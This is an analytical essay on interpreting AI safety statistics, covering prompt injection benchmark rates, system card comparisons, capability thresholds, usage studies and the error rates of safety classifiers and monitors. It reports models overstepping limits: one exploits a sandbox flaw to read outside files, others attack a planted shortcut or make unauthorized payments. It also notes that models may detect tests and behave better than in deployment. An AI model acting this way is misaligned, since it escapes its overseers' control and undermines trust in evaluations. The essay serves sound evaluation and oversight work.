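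Finally, the testers divide either successes by attempts or breached tasks by all tasks. Larch's ten successes in 1,000 attempts could give a rate of 1% by the first method or 16% by the second.

### A hundred attempts

The calculation for 20 attempts on Larch's filter works for any number. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

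$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1% and $k$ at 100, this gives

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Real results can fall well below what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and a hundred attempts on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt rate.

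| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

One reason is that tasks differ. Suppose Larch tests 100 tasks, of which 99 withstand every attack and one always fails. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts at each task, the attackers have still breached only one task, so the rate is 1% where the formula predicts 63%. More generally, if task $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $T$ tasks, then

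$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

Extra attempts add little on a task that already fails half the time, so the failure rate over repeated attempts is always lower when weaknesses are uneven across tasks than when they are even with the same average.

Attempts at the same task are seldom independent either. A hundred identical messages, like Larch's repeated requests, may be little more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, so its prediction is not a worst case.

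The formula can be far off, as it was for Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface. From a single-attempt rate of 17.8%, the formula gives more than 78% by the eighth attempt. The testers reported 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Readers can't work out either reported figure from the single-attempt rate, so a card should report rates at several attempt counts.

### Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra side by side

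Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection (IPI). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. OpenAI's September card reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra. The two results differ in how much a reader can learn about them, so the roughly fourfold gap between the 15-attempt rates may not mean that Astra is four times as vulnerable.

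| Property | Opus 5, in the quoted passage | GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's section on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Named object | The model's name, with no mention of safeguards | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", with no list of the safeguards |
| Stated assumptions | An attacker with 1 or 15 attempts | An attacker with 1, 10 or 15 attempts, who plants instructions in material the agent reads |
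| Named method | The IPI benchmark | The IPI benchmark, covering coding, computer use and tool use |
| Counts with denominators | Percentages only | 1,810 attacks, but no number of scenarios |
| Selection rule | None | "Curated" attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's IPI Arena in 2026, with no criteria for the curation |
| Uncertainty and known gaps | No interval | No interval, though OpenAI calls the rates estimates |
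| Disclosed interests | None | A "collaboration" with Gray Swan, with nothing on payment or editing |
| Trace to records, with dated corrections | None | A dated change log for the whole card, but no test records |

Gaps in the middle column are gaps in the quotation, and Anthropic may fill them elsewhere in its card.

The strongest evidence against a direct comparison is that the two cards report different rates for a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers beat Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time according to Anthropic, and 27.0% according to OpenAI. Both cards name the same model, benchmark and number of attempts, but the attacks, harness or safeguards may have differed. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. The gap could also be due to chance, because each rate is an average over the harmful behaviours that the attackers tried to cause.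 If the 1,810 attacks covered only 50 behaviours, a gap of seven points wouldn't be surprising.

Sol's results still allow a rough comparison between Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's results, and Astra's was about 31% of Sol's in OpenAI's. If those proportions held on either version of the test, Astra's rate on Anthropic's version would have been about 6.3%, against 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore probably resisted these attacks better, but the size of its lead is much less certain, because a harder set of attacks wouldn't necessarily raise every model's rate by the same proportion.

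Sol did better in Anthropic's system card than in OpenAI's, which counts against the idea that Anthropic picked attacks to embarrass OpenAI. OpenAI was launching Astra in September, and a weak result for Sol made Astra's improvement over Sol look larger. That is a reason to want an explanation of the gap, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did anything wrong.

OpenAI's internal results look far better than Gray Swan's. On its own indirect injection tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate fell only from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The number of attempts explains little of this gap, since a crude conversion of Gray Swan's rates to single attempts, using the formula above, still gives a factor of only about 3.5.

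A better explanation may be that the internal tests come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and that OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. A model should do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against. Customers will face other kinds, so Gray Swan's smaller improvement is probably the better guide for them.

Anthropic has published newer cards since Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the IPI benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, so a buyer should read the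 two statements together.

### Who pays the outside testers

Gray Swan's role makes the results more independent than those of a purely internal test, but it is hard to tell by how much. "In collaboration with" could describe a paid contract or an unpaid exchange of data. In its section on prompt injection, OpenAI doesn't disclose who paid, whether Gray Swan could have published a bad result on its own, or whether Gray Swan approved the wording. A company that sells security tests also has a reason to stay on good terms with the few developers who need them.

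Anthropic is similarly brief. Its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card states that the company ran most of the tests itself and that outside evaluators worked on different versions of the model, some with safety training and some without. The card thanks the testers and refers readers to Anthropic's compliance framework for how the company consults outside experts. That section of the card doesn't mention payment or editing rights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the evaluators for the later model, Frontier Design and METR.

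A paid test can still be sound, and not all good testers can work for free. But a disclosure like Larch's about Birch Security would take one line in a 200-page system card.

Outside testers can still reveal incidents that a developer would prefer had not happened. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic included the incident in the system card's summary and rated it low severity. The summary doesn't give the partner's rating, so readers have only the developer's opinion of how serious the incident was.

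### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

Developers also use test results to decide which risk level a model has reached under their own safety policies. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical, real-world systems without human help.
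- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model at this level. It reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. Astra's training data might have included details of those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol on this test, and that it also discovered and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

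OpenAI then had to judge whether these measurements satisfied the definition, and it explained its conclusion in one sentence, which says that the investigation "all together" led to it. Its description of Astra's abilities closely follows the first condition, which requires success against "many" systems, but the expert assessments it describes cover only one browser and one operating system. The condition also rules out human help, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts did in the assessments they led. The conclusion may well be right, but a second team with the same results could reasonably have asked for tests on more targets.

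OpenAI has not published a score at which a model's rating changes from High to Critical, the next level up. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report from November 2026, gives ExploitGym results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and had a High rating. Astra scored 42.4% and the new GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, and OpenAI rates both as Critical. The ratings rise with the scores, but a reader can't tell how OpenAI would rate a model that scored 37%.

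The finding is easier to audit in one respect, because a single working attack proves an ability. OpenAI said it was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. Once the maintainers publish fixes, outsiders can confirm that the flaws were real, as they could with JFrog's. Outsiders would still need OpenAI's logs to see whether Astra found the flaws unaided.

OpenAI had reasons both to avoid a Critical rating for Astra and to want one. The rating obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did so. But the rating also helps OpenAI sell Astra to security teams, because it indicates that the model is extremely good at finding flaws.

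OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and monitoring, but it did not report a failure rate for the whole system or say what rate it would have considered too high.

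### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's finding for Opus 5.5 is harder to support, because part of it is about what the model can't do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

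Across its tests, Anthropic measured only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. Anthropic judged those weaknesses serious enough to stop Opus 5.5 from replacing a scarce expert. It had already called them disqualifying for Mythos 5.1, but held that view "with some uncertainty". If its assessment of Mythos 5.1 was wrong, its assessment of Opus 5.5 probably is too.

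Astra's successes showed what it could do, but a model can fail a biology test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or prompted it poorly. An expert working with the model might also make up for the weaknesses that made it fail alone. Anthropic could make the finding easier to challenge by stating beforehand which results would put the model over the threshold, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend in STREAM.

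The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons has also changed; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the update among its policy changes. A company can have good reasons to improve a definition, but anyone comparing this finding with earlier ones needs to read both versions, because a change in wording could look like a change in the models.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used its judgement to override a test score. It tested how well a version of the model without safety training could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The result fell within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified it as inconclusive because models had become too good for the test to distinguish between them, and because the targets were simulated people. Both objections are sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit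 for publishing a result it could have left out. But the objections would apply to almost any high score on the test, so the test could hardly have shown that a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded protections against biological risks as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so those safeguards, at least, don't depend on how the model compares with its predecessors.

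### Microsoft's hundred products

Some of the most useful red-team evidence includes no success rate. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft's AI red team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues. It draws eight lessons from more than 80 exercises covering over 100 of the company's models, features and applications, and illustrates them with five case studies.

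The cases are such different measurements that averaging them into one failure rate would be meaningless. In one, the team checked how a chatbot responded to a user in distress. In another, it tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for pictures of people at work without specifying anyone's sex. In a third, the weakness was an outdated software component in a video-processing application, a kind of problem security teams have dealt with for decades.

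Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark compares many models on the same questions, while a red team examines one product in its setting and looks for harms that nobody has written a question for yet. They also report that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics because simple methods often work, and that automated tools help red teams test more widely but can't replace people who understand a subject or a culture.

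This is qualitative evidence, much like a set of interviews with experienced engineers. It explains how failures happen, which helps testers decide where to look, but like a postmortem, it can't show how common they are. The products counted in the title are ones Microsoft's team tested, not a sample of AI products in general, and Microsoft chose which cases to report. The lessons about method are the most credible part because other red teams can test them on their own products.

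### What a failed attack leaves open

When a red team's attacks fail, the result is evidence only about the attacks it tried. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate on scenarios like these could still be as high as about 2.3%. The earlier Opus 4.8 had also reached zero across 129 environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, so perfect scores on tests like these may no longer help much in comparing models.

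Anthropic's statement that it hasn't found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way to get past a model's restrictions) in Opus 5.5 is stronger evidence if skilled people searched for months than if a few contractors spent an afternoon on it. A system card that reports a negative result should therefore also give the hours spent, the number of testers and their access.

OpenAI is fairly open about this problem. After the Hugging Face incident, it gave its models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding software. At its maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted services and doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. It doesn't give the number of runs with the result, so readers can't calculate an upper limit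 for Astra. (*Path to Astra*, published two days before the card, gave Sol's rate as 56%, and OpenAI hasn't explained the small difference.)

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in deployment. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions. More runs would not fix this, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass any number of them.

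An accurate result may still describe a system that nobody uses. OpenAI measured how often its models caused harm in simulated workplaces, for example by making a payment without permission. Sol caused harm in 18.8% of cases without the default instructions on asking for confirmation and in 8.0% with them. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. A customer who replaced those instructions could therefore more than double Sol's rate of harm, but Astra's would change little. Readers could not have learned this if OpenAI had published only one rate for each model.

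Companies often test a configuration that deliberately differs from the product. OpenAI's charts of Astra's hacking ability show the model with access intended for approved security professionals, and Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5, acting as an agent, handles malicious requests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Neither result shows how often an ordinary customer would see a failure.

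The product can also change after the tests. According to its change log, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September because a test was misconfigured, but the entry doesn't include the old values. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An attacker has many more than 15 chances to mislead an agent that reads messages all day. Businesses that build on these models also add their own tools, permissions and instructions, and only they can test the result.

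## Measurements of AI systems in use

Companies that run AI systems can measure how customers use them, which a red team can't. Live traffic includes requests that no tester would think of, and it shows how common each kind of request is. But a popular chatbot handles billions of messages a week, many of them private, so staff can't read them all and most users wouldn't want them to. Operators usually take a sample, remove personal data, have a model label what is left and publish only totals. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

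### How messages become percentages

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe their sampling in unusual detail. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from ChatGPT's consumer plans, dating from May 2024 to June 2025, and took one message from each. They left out people who hadn't logged in, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages or had said they were under 18. They also left out deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. Companies ban accounts for misuse, and people probably delete the conversations that embarrass them most, so the sample can't show how common misuse is and may understate sensitive subjects.

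Taking one message per conversation also affects the results, because a conversation with 100 messages counts no more than one with two. Suppose customers have 100 conversations with Larch's assistant. Ten are about programming and contain 20 messages each, and the other 90 are single questions about something else. Programming makes up 200 of the 290 messages, or 69%, but only 10% of a sample with one message from each conversation. Chatterji and colleagues weight their sample to match the number of messages sent each day, but they don't describe any weighting for conversation length. Their "shares of messages" may therefore understate subjects that people discuss at length.

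Next, software removes names and other personal details. Missing a name costs a user some privacy but doesn't affect the statistics. Removing too much can change the label, for example when a letter to a client looks like a private letter because the client's name is gone. Chatterji and colleagues report that OpenAI's tool has "substantial alignment with human judgment" but give no error rate.

A model then labels each message. GPT-5-mini did most of the labelling for the ChatGPT study, using the message, up to ten earlier ones and a list of categories. Anthropic (2026) labels Claude conversations similarly, by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. To test the labels, OpenAI's annotators classified 149 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

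| Label | Agreement between two people | Agreement between the model and the most common human label |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Quality of the interaction | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model scores higher than the people on the first three labels, but the two columns aren't quite comparable, because a vote among three people cancels out some of their individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than one person. When Chatterji and colleagues instead treated the model as one more annotator, agreement on the work label (by a related measure) went from 0.66 to 0.68. The model was therefore about as consistent as another person would have been, which is good enough for a broad split into work and leisure.

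The quality label is much weaker, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27. Chatterji and colleagues still use it to support their finding that people get better results when they ask ChatGPT for advice than when they ask it to do a task. Direct feedback from users also supports this finding, and I'd give that feedback nearly all the weight.

Finally, operators suppress small groups. For the part of the study that linked messages to occupations, a partner company released results only for groups of at least 100 users, so 99 anaesthetists would have been counted in a broader category. This protects individuals but hides rare uses, some of which may be dangerous. The research team also read none of the messages, to protect users' privacy, so it could not check the live sample for strange labels.

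### ChatGPT and Claude

The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, came out in June 2026. Its results look very different from OpenAI's, but its methods do too.

| | ChatGPT study | Economic Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Logged-in adults on consumer plans | Users of Claude's chat and of Cowork, an agent for general office work, with some separate results for Claude Code and for software that calls Claude directly |
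| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | Spring 2026, sampled continuously |
| Unit | One message per conversation | A conversation |
| Sample size | About 1.1 million | Not in the main text |
| Purpose | Work or not | Work, personal or coursework |
| Content | 24 types of request, in seven topics | More than 30 types of output |
| Result on purpose | 73% not for work in June 2025 | About 35% personal on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends |

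People probably do use ChatGPT more for personal matters and Claude more for work, but the 73% for ChatGPT includes students' homework, which Anthropic counts separately from personal use. About a tenth of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching. The results are also about a year apart, and the balance between work and non-work use of ChatGPT had shifted by 20 percentage points in the year before.

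The number of ChatGPT messages about work more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27% because other messages grew eightfold. The falling share is easy to misread as a decline in work use.

Programming shows how much the denominator matters. Chatterji and colleagues contrast 4.2% of ChatGPT messages with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study, a gap of nearly eight to one. But the first figure is a share of all messages and the second a share of work. If every programming message on ChatGPT had been for work, programming would have made up at most

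$$\frac{4.2\%}{27\%}\approx 16\%$$

of work messages, and the gap would be about two to one. The true gap is probably somewhere in between. Chatterji and colleagues do say that the earlier study covered only queries with a possible link to an occupation, but they put that in a footnote.

The Economic Index now samples traffic continuously, which is an important improvement. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled traffic only from 5 to 12 February, and a single week can be unrepresentative. With continuous sampling, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have overstated how much people use Claude for tax help. The spike also provides a useful check on the labels, because outsiders know when taxes are due and can see that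 conversations labelled as tax-related increase at the expected time.

The accompanying survey calls for more caution. Anthropic linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage and reported that 86% felt AI made them faster. To reduce noise, it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which also removed people who tried Claude, found it useless and stopped. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic discloses all of this and states that the survey doesn't represent the general population.

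Labels also tend to lose their definitions when other sources repeat them. Anthropic's classifier labeled 93% of conversations as producing an "artifact", which Anthropic defines as the main output of any kind, including an explanation in the chat window. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) described this as 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes". The classifier didn't measure usefulness, and even a confidently wrong explanation counts as an artifact.

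Figures reported in the same sentence can use different units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, on a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions, reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The first figure is a share of sessions and the second is a share of hours. Because a session may last two minutes or all afternoon, comparing the two doesn't establish that scientists turn to Claude disproportionately for data analysis.

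### A million people a week

Usage studies mostly count common things because rare ones are much harder to count, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The post, from 27 October 2025, estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI gave only percentages, so the head counts below use the figure of more than 800 million weekly users in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

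| Sign | Share of weekly users | Head count at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", and news reports led with a million people. Both are fair descriptions of 0.15%. The percentage helps show what people mostly use ChatGPT for, but planning a crisis service requires the head count. Adding the rows together would double-count users who show more than one sign.

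As with Anthropic's routing bug, the share of users is larger than the share of messages. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or 26 each. At that rate, users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would send about

$$26\times\frac{0.01\%}{0.07\%}\approx 4$$

such messages a week, though rounding in OpenAI's percentages means it could be anything from two to six. The same sum doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used two definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

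The estimates also depend heavily on the detector's mistakes. If a share $\pi$ of users are truly at risk, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, then the share it flags is

$$\pi r+(1-\pi)f$$

Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of users. If it catches everyone at risk but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, only about 0.05% of users are at risk, or 400,000 people. If it never flags anyone wrongly but misses half of those at risk, the true share is 0.3%, or 2.4 million. The same number of flags is consistent with both estimates, which differ sixfold. OpenAI explains the problem well in a footnote by comparing it to testing for a rare disease, but publishes neither error rate and doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for them.

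A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The annual total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week, and only OpenAI can narrow that range.

OpenAI also claimed that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable answers in such conversations, but didn't report how often the model still gives them. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first leaves ten times as many bad answers. The post's other scores don't supply the missing rate. On one set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly. The clinicians who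 graded answers also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Critics wanted to know whether the numbers were going up or down. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, complained in the *New York Times* that the company gave no figures for earlier months and called for regular publication. I think he was right, because a single estimate can't show whether distress rose when the model or product changed, and OpenAI had just made changes it said were improvements.

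Measuring a trend would require a stable method, but OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these. If it publishes 0.10% next year, users may be in less distress or the definition may be narrower. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by running the old and new detectors on the same traffic for a few weeks and publishing both results. Even a reliable rise wouldn't prove that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because people already in distress may increasingly turn to it for help.

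### How long agents work alone

Operators of AI agents count the agents' actions as well as their words. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session, but nearly all of the work is programming. The API covers thousands of different products, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so for the API it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls, such as reading a file or sending a message.

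The median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The headline that Claude "is working autonomously for longer" is therefore true of a tiny share of turns, as Anthropic makes clear. Long turns may still matter most for safety, since an agent can do more damage when it works for longer.

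Turn length is a poor measure of supervision. The programmer may be watching every line or away from the desk, and a faster model will finish the same job in a shorter turn. Anthropic compared its turn-length figure of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and inferred that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. But METR's figure is the time a human would need. If Claude works seven times as fast as a human, it would finish such a task in about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, so it shouldn't have drawn much from the comparison.

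Anthropic found that new users let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

This is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so someone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such people probably differed from occasional users from the start, and the published curves don't follow the same individuals over time. The interruption rate is also measured per turn. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter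 ones.

Approval may involve little supervision. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the program's requests for permission, and many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Statistics on human involvement still count someone who approves a request without reading it as a human in the loop.

Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on its API had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude judged each call from its context. When Anthropic's staff checked these judgements, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The true share with human involvement is therefore probably below 73%, and more than a quarter of calls had none that Anthropic could see, though customers may review the work later, outside its view. (A footnote gives 80%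 as the upper limit for direct human oversight, but the main text gives 80% as the share of calls from agents with any kind of safeguard.)

Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Many were probably harmless, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, which Claude often couldn't distinguish from real attacks. The true risk could be higher or lower than the labels indicate, and a bigger sample wouldn't show which.

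Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has a better check on its labels. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions by Claude. Anthropic compared some of the labels with automatic records of what happened on the computer, and code changes appeared in the records for more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. This comparison is stronger evidence than agreement between two readers of the same transcript, but it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received some other label, and it doesn't test the labels for who made each decision.

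The study also finds that sessions with expert users succeed more often. Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A smooth session could make its user look more expert, so the study may overstate how much difference expertise makes. The study also excludes non-interactive sessions, in which people are least likely to intervene, although Anthropic calls such use a substantial share of activity.

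Measuring time raises similar problems inside a company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But the same study found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If the six hours include waiting, the agents were busy for about 1.2 of them. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes depends just as much on the choice of unit. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that it was over 90% in September.

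### Energy for a median prompt

In August 2025 Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. Google measured this on its own servers, whereas outsiders had mostly estimated electricity use from the hardware they thought companies were using.

The result depends on what Google counted. It included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory used alongside them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and overheads such as cooling. This more than doubled the figure from the 0.10 watt-hours Google got when counting only the active AI chips. Google left out training the model, the networks that carry the prompt and the user's own device. Leaving out training is reasonable when estimating the energy used by one more prompt, but an estimate of the energy needed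 to provide Gemini at all would have to include it.

The median is harder to defend. Half of the prompts use more than 0.24 watt-hours, and the median gives no idea how much more. Suppose that 900 of Larch's prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and 100 long ones use 10. The median is 0.2, but the average is

$$\frac{900\times0.2+100\times10}{1{,}000}=1.18$$

or almost six times as much. Larch's electricity bill depends on the average. Google chose the median so that a few extreme prompts wouldn't distort the picture of a typical one, which makes sense for a user who wonders about a single question. But Google published neither the average nor the number of prompts, and without both nobody can work out the total. The figure also covers only text, so it can't stand for images or video.

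The median can even fall while total consumption rises. If Larch halves the energy of its short prompts and its customers send twice as many long ones, the median falls to 0.1 watt-hours while the total rises from 1,180 watt-hours to 2,090. Google reported that Gemini's median fell 33-fold over a year. That is impressive engineering if the mix of prompts stayed much the same, but it isn't evidence that Gemini's total electricity use fell.

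### Alarms and misses

Safeguards are harder to measure in live use than any of this, because the operator is looking for events that are rare and may be hidden. Suppose Larch's assistant takes a million actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, for a total of about 5,090. The share of alarms that are right is

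$$\frac{100\times0.9}{100\times0.9+999{,}900\times0.005}\approx 1.8\%$$

Larch could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 90% of harmful actions, or that it is right about 99.5% of harmless ones. But its staff would find that 98% of the actions it flags are harmless. The detector is still useful, because checking 5,090 flagged actions to find 90 harmful ones is far easier than checking a million.

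As with cases of misuse, Larch can't work out its catch rate from the alarms alone. The actions it missed are among the 994,910 that raised no alarm, so it has to check some of those too.

A small check puts only a loose limit on how many harmful actions the detector missed. Suppose Larch picks 10,000 unflagged actions at random and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged actions could still be harmful, which is about 298 actions. In that case, the detector would have caught only 90 of 388 harmful actions, or 23%. To expect to find even three of the ten harmful actions the detector actually missed, Larch would have to check about 300,000 unflagged actions. It could reduce that work by checking more of the actions that came close to being flagged and fewer of the clearly routine ones, then weighting the results to match all traffic. This works well unless the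 most harmful actions look routine, which a careful attacker would ensure.

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, a setting in which a classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, or about 40. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, a figure Anthropic called "the honest number".

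The false alarm rate nearly passes the test, because it was measured on ordinary traffic with a stated total. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless, or whether the 10,000 calls include simple actions, such as reading a file, that never reach the classifier. If they do, the false alarm rate among the actions the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%. The calls also come from Anthropic's own staff, who may use Claude Code differently from its customers.

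The miss rate isn't a reliable estimate for the classifier in use. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They exclude actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the ones a classifier finds hardest. Anthropic didn't report a random check of the actions that the classifier allowed. Even if the 52 were a fair sample, about nine misses would give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

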